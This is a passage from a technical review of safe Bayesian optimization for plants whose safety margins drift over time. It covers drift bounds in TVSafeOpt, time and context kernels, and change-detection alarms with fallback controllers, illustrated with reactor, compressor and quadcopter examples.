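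A sudden switch, such as one caused by a new feedstock or a replaced valve, makes all earlier data misleading at once. The more often the plant ran safely at a setting before the switch, the longer the algorithm keeps certifying that setting afterward. Suppose the margin at a setting drops from 0.5 bar to −0.1 bar, and a practical version of the algorithm uses intervals of two standard deviations. If the plant had run there 10 times before the switch, the certificate would typically lapse after 37 more trials. If it had run there 100 times, the certificate would typically lapse after about 450. Holzapfel and colleagues found that SafeOpt can fail on a quadcopter after such switches.

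When conditions change in cycles, old data become correct again. Outside temperature follows the seasons, and a heat exchanger fouls and recovers with each cleaning. An algorithm that discards old readings loses last winter's data just before they become useful again. Repeating an earlier measurement can also fail to reveal a cyclic change. In Li and colleagues' example, the initial setting is safe at steps 0, 50 and 100 but unsafe at steps 25 and 75, so an engineer who repeated the measurement every 50 steps would get the same result every time.

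Sometimes an instrument can measure the cause of a change, such as the outside temperature or, in an example from Berkenkamp and colleagues, a robot's battery level. The safety function may then be fixed if it is defined over both the setting and the measured condition. A reading from a cold day, for example, remains valid for other cold days. Time can also be measured, but Stenger and colleagues point out that it differs from other conditions because each value occurs only once.

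Real equipment often combines several kinds of change. Li and colleagues simulate a station with three gas compressors, in which wear multiplies the power each compressor needs by $1/(1-d_i)$, where $d_i$ is its degradation. At 5 percent degradation, a compressor needs about 5.3 percent more power for the same work. The limits on gas flow also change with the compressor head, which reflects the pressure rise the station has to deliver. SafeOpt tended to keep expanding its certified set regardless of these changes.

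### Changes that the optimizer causes

Trials can themselves alter the plant. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that each experiment causes wear, and the robot arm in Shinde and colleagues' simulations moved the containers that its safe paths depended on. Optimizers can also disturb one another. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) gives an example with three agents that do not communicate. The first keeps its parameters constant, but the function linking them to performance changes because the other two are still tuning theirs. Two optimizers on production units that share a steam supply could affect each other in the same way.

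Whether running trials closer together helps depends on what causes the change. Fouling builds up while the plant runs, with or without trials, so halving the time between trials halves the drift per trial. This agrees with Mandl and Kekkonen's remark that longer gaps between observations increase the effective drift. If the trials themselves cause wear, running them closer together doesn't reduce the wear per trial. An algorithm that needs many trials to certify a better setting may then wear the machine enough to make the certificate wrong.

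### Why some limit on change is necessary

A better algorithm cannot solve this problem on its own. Without some assumption that limits change, no algorithm can certify any setting, however much data it has. The argument has three premises:

1. An algorithm chooses the next setting from its history, meaning the settings tried, the readings and whatever its designers built in. If two plants have the same history, it makes the same choice for both.
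2. If nothing limits change, every history fits two plants. One stays as it is, and on the other the chosen setting becomes unsafe at the next step.
3. A certificate must hold, with the stated probability, on every plant that the assumptions allow.

So whichever setting the algorithm chooses, the assumptions allow a plant on which it fails. A large measured margin doesn't help, because the plant may have changed since the measurement. The same argument applies to the initial safe set and to any fallback controller.

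Choosing at random removes the first premise, because the same history no longer leads to the same setting, but the algorithm can still fail on some plants with high probability. Suppose that every change leaves exactly one of $N$ settings safe. There are then $N$ possible plants, one for each setting that could be the safe one. The algorithm's probabilities of picking each setting add up to one, so on at least one of these plants it picks the safe setting with probability at most $1/N$. On a grid of 10,000 combinations, like the one for the quadrotor, it would fail on that plant at least 99.99 percent of the time.

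A workable method has to deny the second premise. Holzapfel and colleagues call seeking advance guarantees under arbitrary changes an ill-posed problem. Turchetta and colleagues say much the same about certifying unvisited states without prior knowledge, but change over time makes the problem harder. An engineer who does not trust the Lipschitz constant can stay at settings already tried, as long as the plant is fixed. If the plant changes, this no longer works, because every trial takes place at a time for which no measurement exists yet.

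The third premise may seem too strict because it gives a far-fetched plant as much weight as an ordinary one. An engineer could instead accept a certificate that holds on most plants of a given type. If maintenance records showed that one compressor in 10,000 fails in any given hour, a certificate for the next hour could include that risk. This is reasonable, but it still assumes a limit on change, expressed as a probability instead of a fixed bound. It also assumes that the plant's compressor is like those in the records.

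One way to limit change is to assume a drift bound, an upper limit on how much the safety function can change in one time step. Holzapfel and colleagues instead assume a minimum time between mode switches. This gives an algorithm time to learn the new conditions but does not protect the first trial after a switch. They therefore also assume that the controller running when the switch happens will not fail immediately, and that a backup controller is safe in every mode.

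The plant's past data can refute such a limit but cannot confirm it, as with the norm bound and the Lipschitz constant. A plant that has run for a thousand steps without a jump may still jump at the next one. Support for the limit has to come from other sources, such as physics, experience with similar equipment, or restrictions on what people can alter.

### Whether slow change is slow enough

Engineers may reply that real plants do not change suddenly without a cause. Fouling takes weeks and a trial may take an hour, so they could treat the plant as fixed during a campaign. This can be made rigorous for short campaigns. If the margin falls by at most 0.001 bar per trial and the campaign lasts 30 trials, the total loss is at most 0.03 bar. An engineer using LoSBO can subtract both the noise bound and this 0.03 bar from every reading, and the certificates remain valid to the end, provided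 that the initial settings have at least 0.03 bar to spare. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 bar per degree, this shortens the reach from each measured setting by only 0.15 degrees. With a Gaussian process, the allowance may have to be larger, because the prediction is a weighted sum of the readings and the absolute values of the weights can add up to more than one.

This repair requires a number for the drift, so knowing only that the plant changes slowly is not enough. In the table, the drift was a hundredth of the noise, too small to see from one reading to the next, but it still made the intervals wrong within 54 measurements. The important comparison is between how much the plant changes while the data are in use and the margin at the setting in question.

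Safe exploration, by design, tests settings with small margins. On the invented machine with a true limit at 6, five measurements certified settings up to 5.71, where the true margin was 0.16. If the margin at every setting fell by 0.01 per trial, the furthest certified setting would be unsafe after 16 trials, while the starting point would stay safe for 330. The newest certificates fail first, and if performance is best near a limit, they cover the settings the operator most wants to use.

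A slow change in the equipment can also have an abrupt effect on safety. In Tokmak and colleagues' example, a system multiplies its deviation by a constant at every step. Wear that raised the constant from 0.9999 to 1.0001 would be hard to notice, but it would make a stable system unstable. A limit on how fast the equipment wears therefore does not by itself limit how fast the safety function changes.

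Other changes are abrupt, such as when a maintenance crew replaces a valve, a supplier delivers different feedstock, or a manager revises an alarm limit. Unlike a valve failure, these changes usually leave a record, so the plant can stop relying on old certificates if somebody tells the people who run the optimizer.

Hardware experiments so far provide little evidence about long periods of operation. Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, 16 used safe exploration, but only two used methods for functions that change over time. A quadrotor that makes 30 flights of five seconds each has little time to wear out, so its success is weak evidence that a plant can rely on the same certificates for a year.

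## Adding time or a measured condition to the model

A Gaussian process weights an old reading as heavily as a new one because its kernel compares only the settings. Engineers can correct this by giving the kernel a second input. This can be a measurement of whatever is changing the plant, such as the load or the outside temperature, or it can be time if no such measurement is available.

### Conditions that instruments can measure

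*Contextual* safe optimization models the safety function as $g(a,z)$, where $a$ is the setting and $z$ is a condition that operators can measure but the optimizer does not choose. The usual kernel multiplies two similarities:

$$k\big((a,z),(a',z')\big) = k_S(a,a')\,k_Z(z,z').$$

A reading now says a lot about another situation only if both the setting and the condition are similar.

Suppose the reactor's cooling water was at 15 °C when the trial at 150 °C gave a measured margin of 1.5 bar, and that $k_Z$ has the same form and 10-degree lengthscale as $k_S$. If the water warms to 18 °C, the lower end of the interval at 150 °C falls from 1.29 to 0.53 bar, just as it did when the reactor temperature moved by three degrees. With the water at 18 °C, the lower end at 153 °C is 0.13 bar, so the model still certifies that setting. If the water warms to 23 °C, the lower end at 150 °C is −0.92 bar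 and the model certifies no setting.

The algorithm therefore has a separate certified safe set for each condition, and seasonal cycles no longer make good data misleading.

A drawback of adding a measured condition is that the guarantee Berkenkamp and colleagues proved for the contextual version of SafeOpt treats each condition as a separate problem, with its own initial safe set. In practice, readings carry over to nearby conditions, which let the researchers raise the quadrotor's speed step by step. But they chose the speed themselves, whereas the reactor's water temperature depends on the weather. If the water warms from 15 to 23 °C overnight, the model can't identify a safe setting in the morning, so engineers have to supply one that they already know to be safe with warm water. Li and colleagues add that the best setting for a condition can be learned only if that condition comes up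 often.

Contextual methods also don't account for causes that nobody measures. The model treats two readings at 150 °C with water at 15 °C as repeat measurements of the same value, even if they were taken a year apart and the heat exchanger fouled in between. It then becomes overconfident within each condition, just as it would if it included no conditions.

In 2021, König, Turchetta and colleagues dealt with such a hidden cause by adapting GoOSE to keep retuning a drive whose damping drifts, using time as a proxy for the unmeasured change. According to Li and colleagues' comparison of methods, this one has a safety guarantee but no proof of near-optimality, and it needs a known safe setting at every time step. For a drifting drive, someone would have to know in advance a safe setting for each later time step.

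### Forgetting old readings

Unlike a spell of weather, a moment never recurs, so a model that uses time can only decide how much a reading from the past says about the present. Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher proposed the standard answer in 2016, for performance rather than safety. As Mandl and Kekkonen write it, the function changes at each step according to

$$f_{t+1}(a) = \sqrt{1-r}\,f_t(a) + \sqrt{r}\,w_{t+1}(a),$$

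where $w_{t+1}$ is a new random function drawn from the same prior as $f_1$, and $r$ is the drift rate, between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to a kernel that discounts readings by age:

$$k\big((a,t),(a',t')\big) = k_S(a,a')\,(1-r)^{|t-t'|/2}.$$

As a reading ages, the prediction at its setting returns to the prior mean and the uncertainty to its prior value. Brunzema, von Rohr and Trimpe (2022), in *On Controller Tuning with Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, object that machines do not behave like this. Friction tends to increase and stay increased, with no average to return to. An optimizer that keeps discounting old readings also has to explore the whole range repeatedly, which on a real controller means trying unstable settings.

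They propose *uncertainty injection*, which leaves the prediction unchanged and adds a fixed amount to the variance at each step. The table shows both models applied to the reactor's single reading of 1.5 bar at 150 °C, with $r = 0.01$ for forgetting and an added variance of 0.01 per step for injection. The lower ends are two standard deviations below the prediction, and all values are in bar.

| Steps since the reading | Prediction, forgetting | Lower end, forgetting | Prediction, injection | Lower end, injection |
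|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 1.29 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 0.47 | 1.49 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.90 | −0.70 | 1.49 | −0.52 |
| 500 | 0.12 | −1.87 | 1.49 | −2.99 |

The certificate for 150 °C lapses at step 44 with forgetting and at step 55 with injection. The choice of prior mean matters more for safety than this difference. With a prior mean of zero, forgetting is harmless, because a forgotten setting loses its certificate. But if an engineer expects large margins and sets the prior mean to 3 bar, the lower end at every forgotten setting returns to 1 bar, and the model eventually certifies all of them, including a setting whose last reading was below zero. Injection avoids this, because a bad reading keeps its effect on the prediction until new data arrive.

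In simulations of a standard control problem, Brunzema and colleagues found that injection performed better than forgetting and tried fewer unstable controllers. Results improved further when they also built the convexity of the cost function into the model, so that readings near the optimum could inform predictions for distant settings. However, their method has no certified safe set, and neither model puts a hard limit on change. Both treat the change at each step as a random draw from a normal distribution. With a variance of 0.01 per step, a maintenance crew that fits the wrong valve can cause a sudden loss of 0.5 bar, a five-sigma event that should occur less than once in a million steps under the model.

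### What the performance theorems can and cannot lend to safety

Theorists have studied forgetting mostly through *regret*, the total performance lost by not always using the best setting. Earlier proofs for the forgetting model widened the confidence intervals as the campaign went on. Mandl and Kekkonen proved in 2026 that a constant width is enough if the engineer knows the drift rate. In their simulations of 10,000 rounds, the best value of $\beta$, the square of the interval's multiplier, rose from 2.12 at $r = 0.1$ to 6.36 at $r = 0.001$. Information stays useful for longer when drift is slow, so more exploration is worthwhile.

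The constant width should not be used to certify settings, because a safety certificate has to cover the whole campaign. The proof controls the chance of a wrong interval separately in each round and allows for some wrong rounds, since one bad round adds little to an average. If each round had an independent 5 percent chance of a wrong interval, the chance of at least one wrong interval in 100 rounds would be above 99 percent.

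*Manifold-Aware Information Gain and Lower Bounds for Gaussian-Process Bandits* (2026) limits the plant's total change over the campaign instead of its rate of change. It proves that no method can do much better than one that uses only a window of recent readings. A limit on total change is suitable for analysing performance on plants that change in occasional jumps. It is a poor basis for certificates because all of the allowed change could happen in the next step, and every certified setting would need enough margin to survive that.

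### TVSafeOpt and the drift bound

Li and colleagues therefore limit the change in each step. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, models the performance and every safety function with a kernel over setting and time,

$$k\big((a,t),(a',t')\big) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-a'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{2\tau^2}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a lengthscale in time. The engineer also supplies a Lipschitz constant $L$ for distance between settings, as in SafeOpt, and a drift bound $D_t$ for each step:

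$$|g_i(a,t+1) - g_i(a,t)| \le D_t \quad \text{for every setting } a \text{ and safety function } i.$$

The bound may differ between steps, so an engineer could enter a large value for the day of a planned valve replacement. The performance function must also satisfy this bound.

TVSafeOpt repairs SafeOpt's intersection of intervals by widening the stored interval before each use:

$$C_t^i(a) = \left[l_{t-1}^i(a) - D_{t-1},\; u_{t-1}^i(a) + D_{t-1}\right] \cap \left[\mu_{t-1}^i(a) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}^i(a)\right].$$

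In the earlier compressor wear example, the stored interval was 0.4–1.3 bar, the new interval was 0.1–0.3 bar, and the true margin was 0.2 bar. With a drift bound of 0.05 bar per step and five steps between the two intervals, TVSafeOpt would have widened the stored interval to 0.15–1.55 bar. The overlap with the new interval is 0.15–0.3 bar, which contains the true margin.

The certified safe set is then

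$$S_t = \left\{a' : \text{for every } i \text{ there is } a \in S_{t-1} \text{ with } l_t^i(a) - L\|a - a'\| - D_t \ge 0\right\}.$$

TVSafeOpt rechecks every setting at every step, so its safe set can shrink, whereas in SafeOpt a certified setting stays certified. The recheck includes the initial settings, which have to be safe only at the start. TVSafeOpt gives each of them a lower bound of $D_0$, which the first widening reduces to zero. After that, only readings can keep them certified. The proof requires their margins to be at least $D_0$, but the assumption as Li and colleagues state it requires only margins above zero.

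The extra $D_t$ in the certification rule makes a setting safe for one step longer, which helps if a trial starts late. The rule would ensure safety at the current step without it, because the chain of inequalities in the proof would still hold.

### A certificate with an expiry date

The invented machine from the SafeOpt example had a true margin of $0.55(6-a)$, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a first measurement at setting 0 with a lower end of 3.20. Suppose its drift bound is 0.1 per step and nobody measures again. This example also leaves out the Gaussian process. After $n$ steps, the lower end at setting 0 is $3.2 - 0.1n$, and the certified set extends from there by that amount minus the extra 0.1.

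| Step | Lower end at setting 0 | Certified up to | True margin at 0 if drift is 0.1 | True margin at 0 if drift is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 17 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| 31 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | −2.9 |
| 32 | 0 | Nothing | 0.1 | −3.1 |

If the bound is right, the set shrinks early enough. At step 31 only setting 0 is left, and at step 32 the set is empty, although setting 0 still has a slightly positive true margin. If the machine instead drifts by 0.2 per step, setting 0 becomes unsafe at step 17, but TVSafeOpt keeps certifying it until step 31.

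One more measurement, at step 3, could have revealed the wrong bound 14 steps before the setting becomes unsafe. The true margin at that step is 2.7, and a measurement gives an interval of 2.6 to 2.8. The stored interval, widened three times, runs from 2.9 to 3.7. The two do not overlap, so either the machine has drifted faster than the bound allows or some other assumption is false. But somebody has to program this check, because Li and colleagues' formula uses the higher of the two candidates as the new lower end. The algorithm as written would therefore keep 2.9 and continue.

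The bound makes the certified set smaller even if the machine never changes. If the algorithm measures at the furthest certified setting in every step, the widening and the extra margin together take 0.2 off each certificate, so certification stops at about 5.45 instead of 5.82.

### The safety theorem

Li and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting in $S_t$ is safe at time $t$, simultaneously for all $t$. The theorem covers any pattern of change within the drift bound, whether slow, sudden or cyclic, and the algorithm doesn't have to detect changes. The proof fixes the step that fails for SafeOpt on a changing plant. If the stored interval contains the true margin at one step, the widened interval contains it at the next. The Gaussian process interval also contains it, so the overlap of the two does too.

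The other assumptions remain, but the norm bound $B$ becomes harder to meet because it now applies to a function of both setting and time, whose norm grows with the length of the campaign. In Li and colleagues' synthetic test, the safety function's lengthscale in time is 15 steps. With that kernel, a margin that stays at 1 has a norm of at least 2.3 over 200 steps and at least 16 over 10,000 steps. A year-long guarantee therefore requires a larger $B$, and much wider intervals, than a week-long one, even on a plant that hardly changes.

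### The performance theorem

The near-optimality theorem applies to a plant that stops changing. Let $\bar{D}$ be an upper limit on the sum of all the drift bounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, there is some step $k \le k^*$ at which the best setting found so far satisfies

$$f(\hat{a}_k) \ge \max_{a \in \bar{R}_{\epsilon + \bar{D}}(S_0)} f(a) - \epsilon,$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the reachable set from SafeOpt's theorem, here calculated with an error of $\epsilon + \bar{D}$ instead of $\epsilon$.

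This guarantee is much weaker than SafeOpt's for a fixed plant. If the invented machine could drift by 0.1 per step for 20 steps and then settled with the margin it started with, $\bar{D}$ would be 2. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the benchmark is the best performance among settings up to 2, although the machine is safe up to 6. The theorem also guarantees a good setting at only one unidentified step, whereas SafeOpt's result holds at every step from some point on.

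The number $k^*$ may not exist, because it has to satisfy nearly the same sample condition as in SafeOpt, which requires $k/(\beta_k\gamma_k)$ to exceed a threshold. On a fixed plant, new measurements reveal less and less, so the information term $\gamma_k$ grows slowly and the ratio can keep rising. With a kernel that discounts old measurements, new ones stay informative, and $\gamma_k$ grows in proportion to the number of steps. For the safety kernel and noise level in the synthetic test, the ratio never exceeds about $2.2/B^2$. With 100 reachable settings, the condition can then hold only if $\epsilon$ is more than six times $B$. The theorem's guarantee is vacuous in that case, since no two settings can differ in performance by more than $2B$.

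The safety theorem does not depend on this condition. Operators who use TVSafeOpt have a proof about its safety but must judge its performance by experiment.

### Which version the experiments tested

Li and colleagues also describe a practical version that drops $L$ and the extra $D_t$ and, like SafeOpt on the quadrotor, certifies a setting by the lower end of its own interval. Their experiments almost certainly used this version, since the description of the experiments gives the kernels' lengthscales but no Lipschitz constants or drift bounds, and the reproducibility statement refers readers to the practical version.

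If so, they tested the time kernel but not the drift bound. The kernel alone also makes certificates expire. With a time lengthscale of 15 steps and intervals of two standard deviations, the reactor's reading of 1.5 bar would certify 150 °C for only nine more steps. The safety proof would still cover this version if the intervals had the theoretical width and the norm bound were right, but protection against drift would then depend entirely on the engineer's choice of $\tau$ and $B$.

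The synthetic test is the moving disc in which SafeOpt kept classifying an initial setting as safe after it had become unsafe. The optimizer chose from a grid of 10,000 points. Averaged over five runs with different starting points, TVSafeOpt's certified sets contained 99.99 percent fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's. They covered 21 percent less of the safe region, and regret was 67 percent lower. A method that resets after it detects a change had 84 percent fewer violations than SafeOpt, but still far more than TVSafeOpt. The result is convincing, but the conditions suit TVSafeOpt because the disc moves smoothly and regularly and the measurement noise is only 0.01.

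In the harder gas compressor study, three compressors share a demand for gas over roughly three months, and the optimizer chooses the flow through each of them once a day from a grid of 216,000 combinations. Seven safety functions set a lower and an upper limit on each flow and a minimum for the total. The data on demand, compressor head and wear come from earlier research. Li and colleagues ran TVSafeOpt, SafeOpt and *approximate optimization* ten times each. Approximate optimization replaces the curved limits of the compressors with straight lines, and the table gives changes relative to it.

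| Measure | SafeOpt | TVSafeOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe settings in the certified set | −89.2% | −96.8% |
| Coverage of the safe region | −35.7% | −61.0% |
| Regret | +95.8% | +178.3% |

Compared with SafeOpt, TVSafeOpt had 70.4 percent fewer violations, covered 39.3 percent less of the safe region and had 42.1 percent more regret. Some of the improvement in safety comes from certifying fewer settings as safe. If the violations are counts of settings, TVSafeOpt certified about half as many unsafe settings per safe setting as SafeOpt.

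Some unsafe settings remained. The theorem rules these out with high probability if its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption probably failed. A plausible cause is the time lengthscale, which Li and colleagues set to 70 or 80 days, giving readings ten days apart a correlation of about 0.99. That kernel implies that demand changes very gradually, so the model would be slow to follow a sudden rise.

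The study also provides less evidence about wear than it first appears to, because its safety functions change only with the compressor head and the demand. A station's operators would normally know both, so a contextual model could take them as inputs and use time only to represent wear. Such a model might well have covered more of the safe region than one that treats every change as unexplained drift, but the study did not test one.

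### Who could supply a drift bound

*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025), which studies online learning with convex constraints, also relies on a drift bound that holds at every setting. Although the two methods are quite different, both need someone to supply this bound.

People can at least discuss a drift bound, because it has ordinary units, such as bar per day. Process engineers may know from past cleaning cycles how fast an exchanger fouls. Maintenance planners know when a crew will replace parts, and can ask for a large bound on those days or a fresh start afterwards. Plant managers can also create a bound by design, for example by using a buffer tank to blend each new delivery of feedstock with the old one so that the composition cannot jump.

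These people know rates of fouling or blending, but the algorithm needs a bound on how fast the safety margin changes. Somebody has to convert one into the other, which is hardest near the edge of stability. The bound must also hold at every setting, including those nobody has tried.

That last requirement can shrink the certified set. In Li and colleagues' synthetic test, the margin changes by at most about 0.13 per step at the edge of the safe disc, but by up to 0.37 in a far corner of the grid that no optimizer would try. A constant drift bound valid everywhere would have to be 0.37. TVSafeOpt certifies only settings whose margin is at least the drift bound, and no margin in this problem exceeds 1, so it could certify at most 63 percent of the disc. An engineer can reduce this loss by restricting the grid to settings of practical interest, or by using a bound that varies with time if the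 cause of the change is predictable.

If nobody can justify any number, TVSafeOpt's theorem does not apply. The time kernel may still make the optimizer usefully conservative, as constant interval widths do on a fixed plant.

### When the certified set is empty

TVSafeOpt stops if its certified set becomes empty. Li and colleagues note that this can happen because no setting is safe any more or because the algorithm is too cautious to certify the safe ones. On the invented machine, the set is empty at step 32 even if the machine has not drifted and setting 0 still has its full margin of 3.3.

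After the algorithm stops, a reactor keeps running at its last setting, even though that setting's certificate has just lapsed. Any new measurement would then mean running at an uncertified setting, so operators have to act earlier. A constant drift bound $D$ lets them calculate when each certificate will expire. A setting with a lower end of $l$ stays certified without new readings for as many whole steps as fit into $l/D - 1$. Setting 0, with a lower end of 3.2, stays certified for 31 steps, and a setting near the edge with a lower end of 0.29 stays certified for one.

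Operators who run a plant at such a setting have to measure almost continuously to keep the setting certified. They also need occasional trials at a setting with a wide margin, to keep it available as a fallback. Those trials reduce production and provide little information about the optimum, which is a reason to schedule them rather than leave them to the algorithm.

If measurements stop, for example because a sensor fails, operators can use the expiry date as a deadline for handing the plant over to a fallback controller. They should not lower the drift bound just to refill the safe set. An empty set means the data are too old for the assumed rate of change, which is not evidence that the rate was too high.

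### Other learners as a source of drift

*Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* considers several agents that each tune part of one system, and treats their effects on one another as drift. Each agent exchanges settings only with its nearest neighbours. Its model takes the neighbours' settings as ordinary inputs and uses time to represent all the other agents. Before each trial, the agent predicts one step ahead and chooses among the settings that should be safe then.

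The kernel for time is based on how safe optimizers behave. At first they have few certified settings and make small changes. Halfway through they have many settings and make bigger changes, and towards the end they settle near an optimum. The researchers therefore add a rough component to a smooth kernel and give that component the most weight in the middle of the campaign.

In a simulation with eight agents and 50 trials, this method improved performance more than a version that left out time and another that left out communication, and it did so without a safety violation. Giving every agent full information did not help, because each then had to search eight dimensions on a grid so coarse that exploration failed. In a second simulation, four trucks tuned the gains that kept them 100 metres apart behind a leader driving at 30 metres per second, also without a violation.

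The researchers do not prove a safety theorem for the changing problem. Their safe sets rely on a norm bound that must hold for the function each agent sees over time, and that function depends on what the other agents try. The kernel also assumes that all agents start together and finish after a known number of trials. If one unit on a plant began a new campaign while its neighbours were settling down, the neighbours' kernels would assume small changes just as large ones arrived.

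Unlike wear, drift from other optimizers is something engineers can limit by rule. Suppose a reactor's margin changes by at most 0.2 bar for each degree of temperature change in a neighbouring unit. If that unit's temperature may change by at most half a degree between trials, it adds at most 0.1 bar to the reactor's drift bound. Three such neighbours add up to 0.3 bar, so on a site with many optimizers, they would have to change their settings very slowly or run in turn.

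## Detecting a change and returning to a fallback controller

TVSafeOpt protects a drifting plant only if engineers can specify how fast it may change. If they can't, they can treat the plant as fixed until a reading contradicts the model, then discard the old data, return to a cautious controller and start learning again. Stenger and colleagues describe such resets as the main alternative to including time in the model. They expect a time model to do better when engineers know how the plant tends to change, and consider detection promising when engineers don't. Detection depends more on the right lengthscale and noise level, because it compares each reading with the predictions of a model that leaves out change. If the lengthscale is too long, readings at new settings will look like changes even when the plant is fixed.

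### An alarm for surprising readings

Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, developed such an alarm for optimizers concerned only with performance. After each trial at a setting $a$, it compares the reading $y$ with what the model predicted beforehand, and sounds if

$$|y - \mu(a)| > \sqrt{\rho_n}\,\big(\sigma(a) + \eta\big), \qquad \rho_n = 2\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{3\,\delta_B}.$$

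Here $n$ is the number of trials since the last reset, $\sigma(a)$ is the model's standard deviation and $\eta$ is that of the noise. The user chooses $\delta_B$, the acceptable probability of a false alarm. If the function never changes and the model's kernel and noise level are correct, the probability that the alarm ever sounds is at most $\delta_B$. For this bound to hold over an unlimited number of trials, the multiplier $\sqrt{\rho_n}$ has to grow slowly. For $\delta_B = 0.1$, it is 4.0 at the tenth trial and 5.0 at the hundredth.

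The alarm needs no estimate of how fast the function changes. In one simulation of a cart balancing a pole (the cart-pole system), Brunzema and colleagues suddenly raised the friction to 2.5 times its old value. The optimizer with the alarm recovered better than those that assumed a constant rate of change. In all their experiments, it also did better than optimizers that reset at fixed intervals.

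### Event-Triggered SafeOpt

Holzapfel and colleagues combined this alarm with the version of SafeOpt that needs no Lipschitz constant. Their algorithm, Event-Triggered SafeOpt or ETSO, works as follows:

1. It runs the system with a backup controller and sets the safety limit relative to that controller's performance.
2. It explores with SafeOpt for a fixed number of trials.
3. It then keeps the certified setting with the best predicted performance.
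4. After every trial, it checks the alarm. If the alarm sounds, it deletes all data except the latest reading and returns to step 1.

The reset keeps the latest reading because it describes the changed system. This is risky if the reading is wrong. A communication fault like the one in Menn and colleagues' car trials could produce a value that is far too high, and the reset would then delete the older readings that contradict it.

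Recalculating the limit can also loosen it when it should stay fixed. In the experiments, the limit allowed a cost a little over 20 percent above the fallback controller's, so if a change makes the fallback perform worse, the limit loosens too. That may be acceptable when the limit governs how closely a drone follows its path, but a reactor's pressure limit should not change because the fallback controller has got worse.

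The safety proof divides time into periods without change and applies SafeOpt's theorem within each one. To get from one period to the next, Holzapfel and colleagues assume that the alarm detects every change that matters for performance, and that the setting in use when the change happens does not cause a failure. ETSO then returns to the backup controller, which they assume is safe in every operating mode. They also assume a minimum time between changes, the *dwell time*, but do not calculate how long it has to be.

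The alarm can trigger only after a trial has finished, so the first trial after a change runs on an outdated certificate. If detection takes three trials, all three run on the outdated certificate, and during exploration each may use a different setting. The proof therefore requires detection from the first reading. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) also assumes immediate detection in its proof, for a method that compares new treatments with a standard one.

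Each restart also begins a new campaign with its own chance of failure. If that chance is at most 5 percent per campaign, the bound on the chance of any failure rises to 55 percent after ten restarts. Engineers can prevent this by choosing a smaller failure probability for each later campaign, but doing so widens the confidence intervals.

### The quadcopter experiments

Holzapfel and colleagues tuned four gains of the position controller on a Crazyflie 2.1, a small quadcopter, in simulation and on the real machine. The search range included many unstable combinations. They compared ETSO with two versions of SafeOpt, one that stopped exploring after the same number of flights as ETSO and one that never stopped.

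Each simulated run had 60 flights, 15 of them for exploration, and the change came after 30. Battery life limited the hardware runs to 16 or 20 flights, with 7 or 9 for exploration. For the change, the researchers either gave the quadcopter a new path to follow or multiplied the gains of its attitude controller, which adjusts its tilt, by 0.65 in simulation and 0.4 on hardware. Scaling these gains has the same effect as a wrong value for the quadcopter's moment of inertia.

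| Change | Test | Runs in which ETSO reset | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New path at the same height | Simulation | 2 of 50 | None reported |
| New path at the same height | Hardware | 0 of 10 | None reported |
| New path with changes in height | Simulation | 50 of 50 | None reported |
| New path with changes in height | Hardware | 10 of 10 | None reported |
| Altered attitude gains | Simulation | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 for SafeOpt that kept exploring, none for the other two |
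| Altered attitude gains | Hardware | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 for each version of SafeOpt, none for ETSO |

The new path at the same height hardly affected performance, so there was little reason to reset. When the path included changes in height, ETSO reset every time and found better controllers than SafeOpt.

The simulated crashes are strong evidence that outdated certificates are dangerous. They are weaker evidence for the alarm, because in that test SafeOpt also avoided crashing when it tried no new settings after the change.

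On hardware, stopping was not enough. But if ETSO had the same 20 percent risk of crashing per run as the two versions of SafeOpt, it would still complete ten runs without a crash about 11 percent of the time. Holzapfel and colleagues also warn that successive flights were not fully independent, because the previous flight's gains still had some influence on the next one despite a pause between them. In one hardware run with altered gains, ETSO did not reset, so either it missed the change or the change had little effect on that controller.

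In all these experiments, the change came after ETSO had finished exploring and settled on one controller, so they do not show how well the alarm works during exploration, when it is least sensitive.

### Wide thresholds and slow drift

The alarm's threshold is large wherever the model is uncertain, and SafeOpt explores the most uncertain certified settings. Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold can be large during exploration. In the reactor example, with noise of 0.1 bar, $\delta_B = 0.1$ and ten trials since the last reset, the threshold is 0.52 bar at a well-measured setting with a standard deviation of 0.03 bar. At a newly certified setting with a predicted margin of 1.36 bar and a standard deviation of 0.42 bar, it is 2.1 bar. The measured margin there could be −0.7 bar, well past the limit, without setting off the alarm.

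An engineer can add a separate rule that stops exploration after any reading below zero, but by then the plant has crossed the limit. The rule also checks only the setting in use, so it cannot detect a change that affects only other settings.

Slow drift is hard to detect for a different reason. The model's prediction falls about half as fast as the margin, so by the time drift has used up a margin of 0.5 bar, a new reading is typically only 0.25 bar below the prediction. This holds at any constant drift speed.

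In the earlier example, the margin starts at 0.5 bar and falls by 0.001 bar per trial, so the setting becomes unsafe at trial 500. The threshold is about 0.59 bar at that point, and the chance that the alarm has already sounded is only about 2 percent. The alarm typically sounds at around trial 730, when a noise error happens to add to the drift. Li and colleagues similarly criticize ETSO because an alarm that does not sound reliably during a change is a safety risk.

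A straight line fitted to the readings would typically reveal this drift by trial 200, but the alarm checks each reading separately and does not add up small deviations. Brunzema and colleagues suggest other alarms are possible, including ones based on how likely the data are under the model. An alarm that adds up deviations would suit fouling and wear better, provided the plant regularly returns to the same setting.

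Late detection matters less for performance. On a slowly changing test function, Brunzema and colleagues' optimizer had an average regret of 86, compared with 136 for one that never discarded data.

### False alarms and missed changes

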